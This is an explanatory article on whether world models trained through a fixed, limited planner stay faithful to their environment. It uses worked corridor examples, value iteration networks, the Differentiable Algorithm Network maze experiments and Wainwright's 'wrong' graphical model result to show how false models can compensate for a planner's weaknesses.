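# Whether learned world models remain faithful when trained through a fixed planner

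## What does it mean to train a world model through a planner?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. In this field, a world model is a learned function that predicts the next state of the environment, the reward, or both after an action. A planner is an algorithm that uses such a model to choose an action, usually by working out where different actions would lead. *Valdi* (2026), for example, pairs a learned model with model predictive control, in which the agent plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, and then plans again.

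Engineers can train a world model in two ways. In prediction training, they fit the model to recorded transitions and rewards, without using a planner. In training through the planner, they run the planner on the model and adjust the model to improve the actions the planner chooses. The second procedure doesn't directly check the model against the environment. If the planner has a fixed weakness, a model whose errors compensate for that weakness may produce better behaviour than a correct model. How accurately a model trained this way still describes its environment is therefore an open question.

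### Markov decision processes and value iteration

The standard mathematical description of an environment is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value in a state is the expected sum of the rewards that follow, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

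Given $P$ and $R$, value iteration computes the best achievable values. It starts from $V_0(s) = 0$ for every state and repeats one update:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big]$$

The expression in brackets is the value of action $a$, often written $Q(s,a)$. After $k$ updates, $V_k(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect within $k$ steps. The agent takes the action with the largest $Q$ in the last update. As $k$ grows, $V_k$ converges to $V^*$, the value of an optimal policy.

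With a small $k$, nothing more than $k$ steps away affects the calculation. Suppose a corridor has an exit worth 1 two moves to the left and an exit worth 10 seven moves to the right. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going left is worth 0.9 and going right about 5.3. Seven updates are enough to compute both values. After only four, the right-hand exit has not affected any value at the starting square, so the agent walks left even though its model of the corridor is perfect.

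*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives two general bounds for rewards between 0 and 1. The values after $k$ updates are wrong by at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$, and an agent that acts greedily on values wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the two bounds together limit the loss to less than 0.93 after fifty updates. After four updates, the limit is about 118, which is uninformative because no policy can be worth more than 10.

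These are worst cases, and the actions are often optimal well before the values are accurate. In a small worked example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the values take 6 updates to come within 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 59 at 0.9 and 847 at 0.99, but the greedy policy is optimal from the second update. The loss from a short planning horizon depends on where the rewards lie and how the states connect. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* bounds this loss in those terms for planners that have an accurate model.

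### Two objectives

If $M(\theta)$ is the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $A$ is the planner, then the agent's policy is $\pi = A(M(\theta))$. The agent applies the planner to the model and does what the planner outputs. *Differentiable Algorithm Networks for Composable Robot Learning* (Karkus, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses this notation to compare the two training objectives.

Prediction training maximises a likelihood $\ell(M(\theta))$, the probability that the model assigns to the transitions actually observed. In a common special case (Gaussian predictions with fixed variance), as Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, set out, this amounts to least squares:

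$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\| f_\theta(s,a) - s' \|^2$$

Here $f_\theta(s,a)$ is the predicted next state and $s'$ is the real one, and there is a similar term for rewards. The objective doesn't include the planner $A$, so the best $\theta$ is the same whichever planner is chosen later.

Training through the planner maximises $J(A(M(\theta)))$, where $J$ measures performance, either as the reward the agent collects in the environment or as its agreement with an expert demonstrator's actions. In both cases, the objective depends on the planner $A$. If the horizon changes from 4 to 40, the same $\theta$ produces different actions and a different score, and the best $\theta$ quite possibly changes too. The best $\theta$ for a weak planner tends to give a false model, for reasons the next section explains. If the planner is exact and the model class contains the true model, that model is optimal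 for both objectives, though not necessarily the only optimum.

The two objectives can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders, so which model is better depends on the objective. In *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, Amos, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues collected demonstrations from an expert controlling a pendulum subject to damping and a wind-like force, then trained models that had no terms for either. The model fitted to next states predicted them slightly better, but the model trained through the controller imitated the expert better. This trade-off arose because the models could not represent the true dynamics, so the result is not evidence about weak planners.

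### How the training signal reaches the model

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, so training needs the derivative of $J$ with respect to $\theta$. The chain rule splits it into three factors:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi} \cdot \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial M} \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial \theta}$$

The last factor is computed as in ordinary neural-network training. The first is easy to compute when a demonstrator supplies the right action. Otherwise, it has to be estimated through trial and error in the environment. The middle factor, which measures how the planner's output responds to a small change in the model, is difficult to compute. Researchers have three main ways to obtain it.

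The most direct way to train a world model through a planner is to write the planner out as one long calculation and differentiate every step. Ten updates of value iteration become ten layers of a network, and backpropagation (the standard method for tracing an error back to each parameter) runs from the chosen action through all ten layers to $\theta$. *Universal Planning Networks* (Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues, 2018) does this with a planner that is itself a form of gradient descent. The planner starts with a random sequence of actions, uses the model to predict where they lead, and adjusts them slightly to bring the predicted end closer to the goal. It repeats this a set number of times. An outer loss compares the finished plan with an expert's actions, and its gradient passes back through every adjustment into the model. Each operation needs a usable derivative, so designers often replace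 a hard choice with a soft one, such as a weighted average in place of a maximum. Memory and computing time for the backward pass grow in proportion to the number of planning steps.

Differentiating at the planner's solution avoids that growth. Suppose the planner stops at an answer $w^*$ that satisfies some condition $f(\theta, w^*) = 0$. For value iteration, the condition is that one more update would change nothing. The implicit function theorem then gives

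$$\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial \theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}$$

as long as the inverse exists. The path that the planner took to $w^*$ has dropped out. Nikishin and colleagues apply this to the value iteration equation, with a smooth substitute for the maximum. Amos and colleagues apply it to model predictive control, where the condition is the set of equations that hold at a constrained optimum, and their backward pass costs one extra solve of a simpler control problem, however many iterations the planner ran. Engineers still train this way: *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) describes a quadrotor controller in which gradients flow through the control solver into the network that sets its costs, and the same solver then flies the machine.

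However, the formula holds only at an actual solution. Amos and colleagues warn that the gradient will usually be wrong if the solver stops early or if no fixed point exists (which often happens with neural-network dynamics). This method therefore suits a planner that solves a problem exactly, even over a horizon of only five steps, but not a planner stopped after a few iterations.

Planners that sample need a different training method. The best-known example is Monte Carlo tree search, which *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) describes clearly. Each simulation starts at the current state and moves down a tree of possible futures, favouring promising branches, until it reaches a state it has not visited. It estimates the value of that state, then uses the estimate to update the averages back along the path. After a set number of simulations, the agent takes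 the most-visited action. This is hard to train through because the choice of branch is discrete. A tiny change in $\theta$ can send a simulation down another branch, which produces a different tree and makes the loss jump.

Mittal and Lee (2024), in *Differentiable Tree Search Network*, get round the jumps by drawing each expansion at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly with the model, and minimising the average loss over the trees that could result. If $\mathcal{L}(\tau)$ is the loss for a finished tree $\tau$, and $n_t$ is the node that the search expanded at step $t$, the gradient of the average is

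$$\mathbb{E}_\tau \Big[ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\tau) + \mathcal{L}(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(n_t|\tau_t) \Big]$$

where $\tau_t$ is the partial tree at that step. The term on the left is plain backpropagation through the tree as drawn. The term on the right is a policy-gradient estimate, known as REINFORCE, which makes expansions that ended in a high loss less likely next time. It never has to differentiate the choice itself, but it is noisy, because a long series of choices shares a single outcome. Mittal and Lee reduce the noise by charging each expansion only with the change in loss from that point on. Their search runs on a learned world model. Guez and colleagues use the same two-part gradient but give the search a correct simulator, so in their system only the search learns.

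### A worked case: value iteration networks

*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu et al., 2016) presents a network that is easy to analyze because each part of value iteration has a visible counterpart in it. The network receives a picture of a grid and the agent's position, and its task is to find a path around obstacles to a goal.

A small convolutional network first turns the picture into a reward map with one number per square. The planner then applies a convolution, which computes a new number for each square as a weighted sum over the 3×3 block around it. Value iteration does very nearly the same thing. A single move reaches only neighbouring squares, so $\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V(s')$ is also a weighted sum over the neighbourhood. The convolution weights therefore stand for discounted transition probabilities, with one set of weights for each action. Max-pooling across the sets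 keeps the largest result at every square, which is the $\max_a$ in the equation. Repeating both operations $K$ times with the same weights gives $K$ steps of value iteration.

At the end, the network takes the $Q$ values at the agent's own square, and a final layer converts them into a probability for each move. The loss compares those probabilities with the move that an optimal demonstrator made. This comparison is the only training signal for the reward map and the transition weights. The loss doesn't compare the weights with the moves that really happen on the grid, or the reward map with any real reward. Because of the final layer, no particular set of weights has to correspond to "left" or "up". Tamar and colleagues describe the learned rewards and transitions as "not necessarily the true" ones.

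On maps outside its training set, the network reached the goal in 99.3% of trials for 16×16 grids and 97% for 28×28 grids, compared with 87.6% and 74.2% for an ordinary convolutional network. Tamar and colleagues plotted the learned reward map and found large negative values at obstacles, a large positive value at the goal, and a small negative value everywhere else.

They also chose $K$, the planning budget, in proportion to the size of the grid, so that information could travel from the goal to every square. Plaat, Kosters and Preuss (2020), in *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey*, point out that the number of layers caps the number of planning steps, and count this as a limitation of the design. A designer with less computing power, or a bigger map, would have to settle for a $K$ too small for the information to reach every square.

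### How a planner can fall short

A fixed planner is one whose rules and budget stay the same while the model trains. The error that matters most here is the short horizon in the corridor example. Designers often reduce this error by adding a leaf value, a learned estimate of future reward, where the lookahead stops. The planner's choices then depend heavily on how good that estimate is. However, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that a short horizon worsens the policy when the model is exact but can yield a better policy than the true horizon when the model is estimated from data.

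A sampling planner can also draw too few samples. The search in *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) has three settings: how many actions it draws at each state, how many next states it draws per action, and how deep it goes. If the best action is not among those drawn, the planner cannot choose it, however accurate the model is.

The state may also be uncertain. A robot with a camera may not know exactly where it is, and can at best keep a belief, meaning a probability for each place it might be. Planning properly with beliefs takes a great deal of computation. One approximation that needs less treats the most likely state as certain. Another, QMDP, averages the action values over the belief but assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, so it assigns no value to an action whose only benefit is information.

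Lastly, the planner may optimise badly. With continuous actions and a long plan, it can settle on a sequence that no small change improves, although a much better one exists. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) describe the search space of learned video models as vast and unstructured. They add randomness to the planned states to keep the planner from getting stuck this way.

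### Faithful and useful

A model is faithful if its states, actions and rewards, read with their stated meaning, predict what the environment does. If the model predicts that an action labelled "right" leads to the next square, then moving right in the environment should lead there. A model is useful to a given planner if the planner behaves well when it runs on that model. Faithfulness depends only on the model and the environment, but usefulness also depends on the planner and the task, so shortening the horizon can make a useful model useless.

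The corridor model was faithful, but a four-step planner could not use it to plan well. By contrast, the value iteration network plans well with a model that is partly false if walls stop the agent. Its transition weights are the same at every square, so they cannot represent the difference between moving into a wall and moving across open floor. The plans are still right because the learned reward map heavily penalizes walls, as Tamar and colleagues note in a footnote.

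Faithfulness comes in degrees. A model can be accurate on open floor, for example, and wrong beside walls. We can also judge whether a model is faithful only if its predictions have a stated meaning. The model that Srinivas and colleagues trained predicts vectors of numbers that nobody assigned a meaning to, so someone has to interpret them before we can ask whether the predictions are true.

Training through a weak planner can favour model errors that improve behaviour. The reverse problem arises when a planner exploits errors in its model and behaviour gets worse. Tree search, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns, exploits any inaccuracy it finds, so it tends to choose actions that the model overrates.

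## Why would training move the model towards the planner's errors?

Training through the planner affects a model differently depending on how well the planner acts when it has the true model, $M^*$. As before, $J(A(M))$ is the planner's performance on a model $M$.

### Two cases

Suppose the planner acts worse with the true model than with some other model $M'$ that training could reach:

$$J(A(M')) > J(A(M^*))$$

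If a model $M'$ scores better than the true model when used with the planner, the true model is not the optimum of training. A successful optimiser ends at $M'$ or at a model that scores even better, however much data it has. $M'$ contains an error that offsets an error of the planner, which is called compensation.

The inequality only matters if such an $M'$ exists. One always exists for value iteration with a short horizon, provided that training can change both the rewards and the transitions freely. Take a model in which every action ends the episode immediately and gives a reward of $Q^*(s,a)$, the true long-run value of that action. One update of value iteration on this model gives $Q^*$, and further updates don't change it, so the planner picks an optimal action whatever its horizon. This model describes the environment badly, since it predicts that every episode ends after one action,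 but no model can score higher. So whenever a short horizon makes the planner act suboptimally on the true model, some false model scores higher than the true one.

In the other case, the planner already acts optimally with the true model $M^*$, so no other model can score higher and $M^*$ is an optimum. The absurd one-move model is also an optimum, as is every other model that leads the planner to equally good actions. The score therefore under-determines the model, and training on it moves the model neither away from the truth nor towards it.

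*QMDP-Net* (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2017) makes the same distinction between the cases. It trains a model through QMDP, an approximate planner that ignores uncertainty after the next action, and notes that the true model would be the perfect solution to its learning problem only if the planner were exact. In later work on robot navigation, Karkus and colleagues gave value iteration enough steps for the mazes and trained one model on prediction and another through the planner. The prediction-trained model earned an average reward of 12.693, and the model trained through the planner earned 12.692. A tie is expected in the second case, but it doesn't show whether the model trained through the planner was accurate.

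Recent work suggests that good models with failing planners are not rare. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) cites a system called IMWM as evidence that the cross-entropy method, a planner that samples action sequences and resamples around the best ones, fails on a finite budget even with perfect dynamics. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a model whose planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away, and concludes that the gap could be closed without improving the model. In the earlier study it builds on, the least accurate of three checkpoints gave the best planning over long distances, though three checkpoints are very few. None of this work involved training through the planner, so it supports the premise that a planner can fail on a good model, but not the conclusion that training would move the model towards the planner's errors.

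A more direct test is to introduce errors into a model by hand and see whether the planner performs better. Karkus, Hsu and Lee did this in a maze where the robot doesn't know its own position. With the correct model, QMDP reached the goal in 63.2% of trials. It failed when the robot should turn left from some of its possible positions and right from others, because on average either turn could look worse than staying put. The robot then stayed where it was, learned nothing about its position, and got stuck. The researchers multiplied the model's penalty for staying by 50 and its penalty for turning right by 10, leaving the planner unchanged. Success rose to 93.0%, and the average reward, calculated with the original penalties, rose from 1.09 to 4.96. The improvement depended on how the model was changed, since raising only the penalty for staying, by a factor of 20, brought success to just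 65.0%.

### What the argument assumes

Training can end at a compensating model only if the model class can represent the useful error, the optimiser finds it, and the objective has no prediction loss strong enough to prevent it. Any of these conditions can fail in practice. For example, if an engineer fixes the transitions by hand, training cannot introduce a compensating error in them.

Using a planner during training doesn't by itself move the model towards the planner's errors, either. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) addresses planners that drive a prediction-trained model into states that were rare in its training data, where it predicts badly. The paper's method corrects the trajectories the planner produces and fine-tunes the model on them. The planner then determines which data the model trains on, but the target is still what the environment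 does. This training aims to make the model more accurate in the states the planner visits, which is the opposite of compensating for the planner's errors.

### A corridor that is one step too long

We can work through the first case by hand in a made-up corridor, smaller than the earlier one, with four cells numbered 0 to 3. In cell 0 the agent can take a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or move right. Each move right takes it one cell further, and reaching cell 3 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking to cell 3 is worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, so the agent should walk.

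A planner with a two-step horizon gets only as far as cell 2, where there is no reward. It computes a value of 0 for walking and 1 for taking the reward, so the agent takes the reward. The agent loses 7.1 even though the model is perfect.

Now change one number in the model. Let "right" move the agent two cells with probability $p$ and one cell otherwise, with cell 3 as the end of the line. In the real corridor, $p = 0$. In the model, two moves reach cell 3 unless both are single steps, which has probability $(1-p)^2$, so the planned value of walking is

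$$0.9 \times 10 \times \big[1 - (1-p)^2\big] = 9(2p - p^2)$$

This exceeds 1 as soon as $p$ passes 0.057. A 6% chance of something that never happens is enough to get the agent out of cell 0. From cell 1 it plans again, and there even the true model would put the 10 within reach. At $p = 0.684$ the planned value is exactly 8.1. The planner then has the right action and the right value, both from a false model. (A four-step planner learned a similar false jump when Karkus and colleagues trained it on a small grid with puddles.)

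The final value of $p$ depends on the training signal. If the signal is the reward that the agent collects, it is 8.1 for every $p$ above 0.057 and 1 for every $p$ below it. Because the reward is constant on each side of 0.057, plain gradient descent starting from the true model would get no gradient and stay there, even though the true model is not the optimum.

Imitation removes that obstacle if the planner's choice is soft, meaning that it picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{value}}$. Suppose the demonstrator always walks. At $p = 0$ the planner walks 27% of the time, and the planned value of walking rises by 18 per unit of $p$, so the first training step moves the model away from the truth. A higher planned value always makes the demonstrated action more likely, so the gradient keeps its sign beyond 0.684 and training continues towards $p = 1$, where the model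 predicts that every move covers two cells.

If training uses only cell 0, with its true value of 8.1 as the signal, the optimal $p$ is 0.684. In cell 1, the true value is 9 and the two-step planner computes $9 + p$, so it is correct when $p = 0$. Fitting both cells with equal weight on the squared errors gives a $p$ of about 0.665. A more flexible model, with a separate $p$ for each cell, can fit both values exactly by setting $p$ to 0.9 in cell 0 and to 0 in cell 1. The extra capacity does not make the model faithful here, because the error becomes concentrated in cell 0, where the planner's horizon is too short.

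A prediction loss moves the model back towards the true dynamics. Every recorded move in the real corridor covers one cell, which the model predicts with probability $1-p$, so the loss per move is $-\log(1-p)$. Adding this to the imitation loss with equal weight lowers the optimal $p$ from 1 to about 0.21. The model becomes fully accurate only when the weight on prediction is above about 13.

With a three-step planner, the same corridor is an example of the second case. The planner walks under the true model and under every other value of $p$, so the reward collected is the same for all of these models. If the reward at the end stays at 10, only $p = 0$ matches the value of 8.1. If that reward can change too, $p = 1$ with a reward of 9 also gives 8.1, though a second goal in the corridor might rule out some of these wrong models.

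### What the false model costs

At $p = 0.684$ the two-step planner behaves perfectly, so the costs appear only when something changes. The simplest change is a better planner. Running on the true model, a three-step planner computes 8.1 for walking. On the false model it computes

$$9 - 0.9(1-p)^2 = 8.91$$

because it now counts the false jumps as well as the third step that they were standing in for. In this corridor the agent still walks. But if the reward in cell 0 were 8.5 instead of 1, the two-step planner would correctly take it, and the three-step planner would walk past it for 8.1. More computation would make the behaviour worse.

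Karkus and colleagues found hints of this in 2017. They trained a model through 90 iterations of planning on small random grids, then tested it on four maps of real buildings with more iterations. Success rose on all four maps when they doubled the iterations to 180. At 450, it rose further on two maps but fell on the others, from 93.2% to 92.0% and from 96.0% to 91.4%. They suggest that the learned model can overfit to the number of iterations used in training. This is weak evidence, because the falls are small and the larger maps needed more planning anyway, but it is consistent with the corridor example.

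The environment can also change. Suppose cell 2 now contains a pit that ends the episode with no reward. The agent can no longer reach cell 3, so it should take the reward of 1, and with the true model the two-step planner would do so. In the false model, a single step followed by a double step clears the pit with probability $0.316 \times 0.684$, or 21.6%. The planner multiplies this by the reward of 9 and gets an expected reward of 1.95, which is more than 1, so the agent walks into the pit.

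In their 2019 navigation work, Karkus and colleagues describe this tradeoff in general terms: models trained through the planner perform better in their own system but are less reusable elsewhere. They consider this acceptable when no better structure is known. The corridor example suggests the tradeoff is more serious, because reuse can include giving the same agent a faster computer as well as moving the model to another robot.

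### Transitions, reward or leaf value

Like a false jump, a false reward or a leaf value can repair the two-step planner. Suppose the transitions are true but the model gives a false reward of 9 for arriving in cell 2. Two moves then earn $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. If the whole model is true, the planner can instead add a leaf value in cell 2. The agent is one move from the goal there, so the correct leaf value is 10, and $0.9^2 \times 10$ is again 8.1.

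| What changes | Two-step planner's value for walking | Three-step planner's value | Is the world model true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8.1 | Yes |
| Transitions ($p = 0.684$) | 8.1 | 8.91 | No |
| Reward of 9 in cell 2 | 8.1 | 16.2 | No |
| Leaf value of 10 in cell 2 | 8.1 | 8.1 | Yes |

The two-step planner can't distinguish the last three rows. If training can adjust all three parts, it can divide the correction between them. For instance, a false reward of 4.5 and a leaf value of 5 also give 8.1. The division depends on which parameters training can change, where they start and which ones change fastest. The world model stays accurate only if the leaf value takes the whole correction, so the leaf value matters to anyone who later wants to interpret the model.

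The false reward does worst with a third step because the planner counts the goal twice, once through the reward in cell 2 and once on arrival in cell 3. A more careful false reward avoids this. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, prove that for any leaf value $L$ the altered reward

$$R_L(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - L(s) + \gamma L(s')$$

gives the same total along any path as the leaf value does, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state. The terms for the states in between cancel. With $L = 10$ in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere, arriving in cell 2 pays 9 and leaving it costs 10, so a three-step planner gets 8.1 as it should. Yet a person who read the reward function literally would still conclude that the corridor pays 9 in cell 2 and nothing in cell 3. It is a false description that happens to survive a change of horizon.

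A leaf value can't reproduce every altered reward, because it depends only on where a path ends, while a reward can depend on every step of it. This makes no difference for a planner whose only fault is a short horizon, because the correct leaf value fixes that fault completely. But sampling planners make mistakes throughout the tree, which a leaf value can't correct. Sorg and colleagues tested this in small mazes with pits, using a planner that drew only two possible next states per action. Freely altered rewards led to near-optimal behaviour at every depth they tried. The exact leaf value did worse at depth 3 than at depth 1 because the deeper tree contained more sampling error.

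A leaf value therefore protects the model from only one kind of planner error. Training may also make the leaf value itself inaccurate. In the same study, leaf values trained for performance beat the exact ones when the planner was a form of Monte Carlo tree search that looked five steps ahead. This puts the error in the leaf values, which is better than having it in the model. Even an accurate leaf value holds for only one set of goals. If the 10 moves to another cell, the agent has to relearn its leaf values, but it can still use the transitions.

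### An earlier result in statistics

Statisticians found the same effect in a setting without actions or rewards. A Markov random field is a probability model of many linked variables, such as the pixels of an image in which neighbours tend to match. Its parameters $\theta$ set the strength of the links. Cleaning up a noisy image requires the marginals, which are the probabilities of each value for each variable. When the links form loops, computing the marginals exactly takes too long for large fields, so practitioners use approximate algorithms that pass numbers along the links until the numbers stop changing.

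Wainwright (2006), in *Estimating the “Wrong” Graphical Model*, asked how to fit the parameters when such an algorithm will later use them. Let $\mu(\theta)$ be the exact marginals and $\tau(\theta)$ the approximate ones. Ordinary maximum likelihood, given unlimited data, finds the true parameters $\theta^*$, for which $\mu(\theta^*)$ equals the observed frequencies $\mu^*$. Wainwright's estimator puts the approximation into the fitting step as well, and finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ for which

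$$\tau(\hat\theta) = \mu^* = \mu(\theta^*)$$

In general, $\hat\theta$ differs from $\theta^*$ even with infinite data, which statisticians call inconsistency. For the algorithm he tested, the estimate has an explicit formula, in which each link strength includes a weight taken directly from the algorithm. The fitted model therefore depends on the inference method as well as the data.

The benefit appears in the prediction step. Wainwright considered a noisy observation $Y = \alpha Z + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,W$, where $Z$ is the signal, $W$ is noise and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a perfect observation). At $\alpha = 0$ the prediction depends only on the model. The approximate algorithm then gives exactly the right marginals with the wrong parameters, because the error in the parameters cancels the algorithm's own error, much as it does in the corridor at $p = 0.684$. With the right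 parameters, the algorithm generally gives the wrong marginals.

As $\alpha$ rises, the observation alters the problem and the cancellation is no longer exact. Wainwright proved that the cancellation degrades gradually, because for this class of algorithms a small change in the parameters changes the marginals only proportionally. Near $\alpha = 1$ the observation dominates and the choice of parameters hardly matters. In a simulation on a grid of 64 variables, the wrong model predicted better than the true one up to about $\alpha = 0.40$, and slightly worse beyond that.

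This proves that a false model can be better than the true one for a limited algorithm, even with unlimited data. It does not prove that training through a planner will find such a model. Wainwright maximised a substitute for the likelihood, built from the same approximation as the inference step, rather than training on prediction error. He showed that the resulting parameters had an advantage, but they need not be the best for the task. The data also constrain his wrong model, because the algorithm has to reproduce the observed frequency of every variable and every linked pair. A model trained only on a planner's actions has no comparable requirement to match the transitions that the agent records, so it can drift further from them.

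The result also depends on the inference being approximate. *Minimum Conditional Description Length Estimation for Markov Random Fields* (2016) attributes the benefit of incorrect parameters to fields where exact inference is intractable. It divides a large field into parts small enough for exact inference, so that good parameter estimates and good predictions no longer conflict within each part.

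## What happened in experiments with weak planners?

In 2019, Karkus and colleagues showed that training a model through a weak planner can make the model compensate for the planner's weaknesses. In their system, the Differentiable Algorithm Network, the robot's algorithms stay fixed and training changes only the models.

### Two puddle problems

Karkus and colleagues began with two problems small enough to check by eye. The first is a grid of nine cells, lettered A to I row by row. The robot starts in A. An apple in G, two cells below, gives a positive reward, and puddles in D and E give negative rewards. The only dry route goes through B, C, F, I and H and takes six moves. Value iteration with six or more updates finds it. With four updates and the true model, the planner can't find it, because every route to the apple of four moves or fewer crosses a puddle.

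The researchers then trained the model through the four-step planner, and the robot took the dry route. The learned transitions predicted that moving right from A lands in C, with similar jumps further along. With these jumps, the route takes only three moves: A to C, C to I, I to G. The corridor example had the same kind of false jump, but here gradient descent found it. The false prediction does no harm on this grid because the robot really moves one cell at a time and plans again from its actual position after each move.

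In the second problem, the robot starts in a known position, A, but never observes its position again. Each action fails with probability 0.4 and leaves the robot where it was. The robot has to go right to B and then down, but there is a puddle below A. The best policy is to move right several times, until the robot has almost certainly left A, and then go down. The robot's planner can't find this policy because it treats the most likely position as certain.

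With the true model, this shortcut goes wrong after one move. The robot is in B with probability 0.6, so it treats B as certain and goes down. But 40% of the time it is still in A, and the downward move works 60% of the time, so it ends up in the puddle 24% of the time. Training through the planner raised the model's failure probability from 0.4 to over 0.5. Under the trained model, A is still the most likely position after one move, so the robot moves right again.

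Karkus and colleagues don't give the exact value, but we can work out what different values would do. Call the model's failure probability $q$, and suppose that a wall stops the robot from going past B. After $n$ moves to the right, the model gives a probability of $q^n$ to the robot still being in A. The robot goes down once $q^n$ falls below one half:

| Model's failure probability $q$ | Moves right before going down | Real chance of entering the puddle |
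|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (true) | 1 | 24% |
| 0.50 to 0.71 | 2 | 9.6% |
| 0.71 to 0.79 | 3 | 3.8% |

So $q$ controls how cautious the robot is, and it is not a reliable estimate of how often the wheels slip. Engineers sometimes make the same change by hand. Karkus and colleagues note that Monte Carlo localisation, a common method for tracking a robot's position, is known to work better when its model overestimates the noise in the robot's movements.

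### A maze larger than the planner's horizon

The main study used a simulated robot in random 19×19 mazes with furniture. The robot's cell and its heading (one of four) give 1,444 possible states. It can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay. The reward is 20 for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision and −0.1 for any other action. In the simplest version, the robot sees its own position and has a complete map. A trial succeeds if the robot reaches the goal within 238 steps.

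Both kinds of training used 10,000 random mazes with five trajectories from each, and every test used 500 new mazes. Prediction training used labelled records of where each action led and what reward followed. Training through the planner used only a demonstrator's actions. The demonstrator was SARSOP, a near-optimal planner with a complete model of the environment. The table gives the success rate and average reward for each version of the system.

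| Limit on the system | Prediction training | Training through the planner |
|---|---|---|
| None (200 updates) | 100%, 12.69 | 100%, 12.69 |
| 25 updates | 59.0%, 5.46 | 97.8%, 12.05 |
| One transition rule for all cells | 34.2%, −554.3 | 100%, 12.69 |
| 25 updates and one transition rule | 33.2%, −510.8 | 95.0%, 11.24 |
| Position unknown, QMDP planner | 63.8%, 4.27 | 99.6%, 11.85 |

With a 25-update planner, the prediction-trained model failed because most goals were more than 25 steps away. Its successful trips averaged 19.5 steps, compared with 32.8 for the planner with 200 updates. Training the model through the 25-update planner recovered nearly all the lost performance. Successful trips then averaged 34.1 steps, so the robot was again reaching distant goals by fairly direct routes.

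The two models in this comparison differ in training data as well as objective, since only one learned from a good demonstrator. However, the demonstrations gave no advantage when the planner had 200 updates. They helped only when the planner was too weak for the maze, as expected from the compensation argument.

Karkus and colleagues also found that the learned transitions overestimate how far actions move the robot, but they don't report by how much. The model assigns probabilities only to the 3×3 block of cells around the robot, with four headings for each cell, so a single action can't jump over a cell as it did in the puddle grid. The extra distance probably came from diagonal steps, or from turns that also carry the robot forward.

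### When the model is restricted as well

In two rows of the table, the model has to use one rule for the whole grid instead of learning separate transitions for each cell. Such a rule is nearly right, because the robot moves the same way everywhere except at walls and furniture. But the most likely single rule averages successful moves with blocked ones, so it predicts that pushing against a wall will sometimes get the robot through.

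With prediction training, the robot collided with something in 65.8% of trials and succeeded in the other 34.2%. The average return across all trials was −554. A robot that hit a wall at all 238 steps would collect about −909 after discounting, so the average suggests that in failed trials the robot kept pushing against the same obstacle until time ran out.

Training through the planner eliminated the collisions. As in the value iteration network, the learned rewards made up for transitions that couldn't represent walls, in this case through an inflated penalty for collisions. The robot kept farther away from obstacles and did as well as it had with an unrestricted model. The planner's horizon was long enough, so the false reward compensated for the restricted model class. This result is not evidence about weak planners, although the training method is the same.

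With both restrictions in place, training produced a more specific error. The robot usually moves forward after a turn, and the learned transitions combined the turn and the move into one action, which saves the planner a step at every corner. Karkus and colleagues list inflated collision penalties for this system too, so two false parts of the model each compensated for a different limitation. The success rate was 95.0%, with no collisions. The combined action is wrong whenever the robot has to turn around completely, but the mazes seldom required that.

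### A planner that expects its uncertainty to disappear

The last row of the table uses QMDP, which first runs value iteration as if the robot could always see its position. This gives a value $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. It then averages these values over the belief $b(s)$, the probability that the robot is in state $s$:

$$q(a) = \sum_s b(s)\, Q(s,a)$$

The robot takes the action with the highest $q(a)$. The average accounts for the robot's current uncertainty, but each $Q(s,a)$ assumes that the robot will know where it is from the next step onwards.

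For example, suppose the robot is equally likely to be in either of two places. In one, going left leads straight to a goal worth 10 and going right leads to a dead end worth 0. In the other, the directions are reversed. Left and right are each worth 5 on average. Staying is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, because QMDP assumes the robot will know its position at the next step and can then go the right way. So the robot stays, and if its sensors show the same thing as before, its belief doesn't change and it stays again.

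A false penalty can fix this. A penalty of 2 for staying isn't enough, because staying is still worth 7. A penalty of 5 lowers its value to 4, and the robot moves. Left and right are still tied, and in a real maze a tie can make the robot turn back and forth. A small extra penalty for turning right breaks the tie. Karkus and colleagues made both kinds of change by hand in the 2017 maze experiment described in the previous section.

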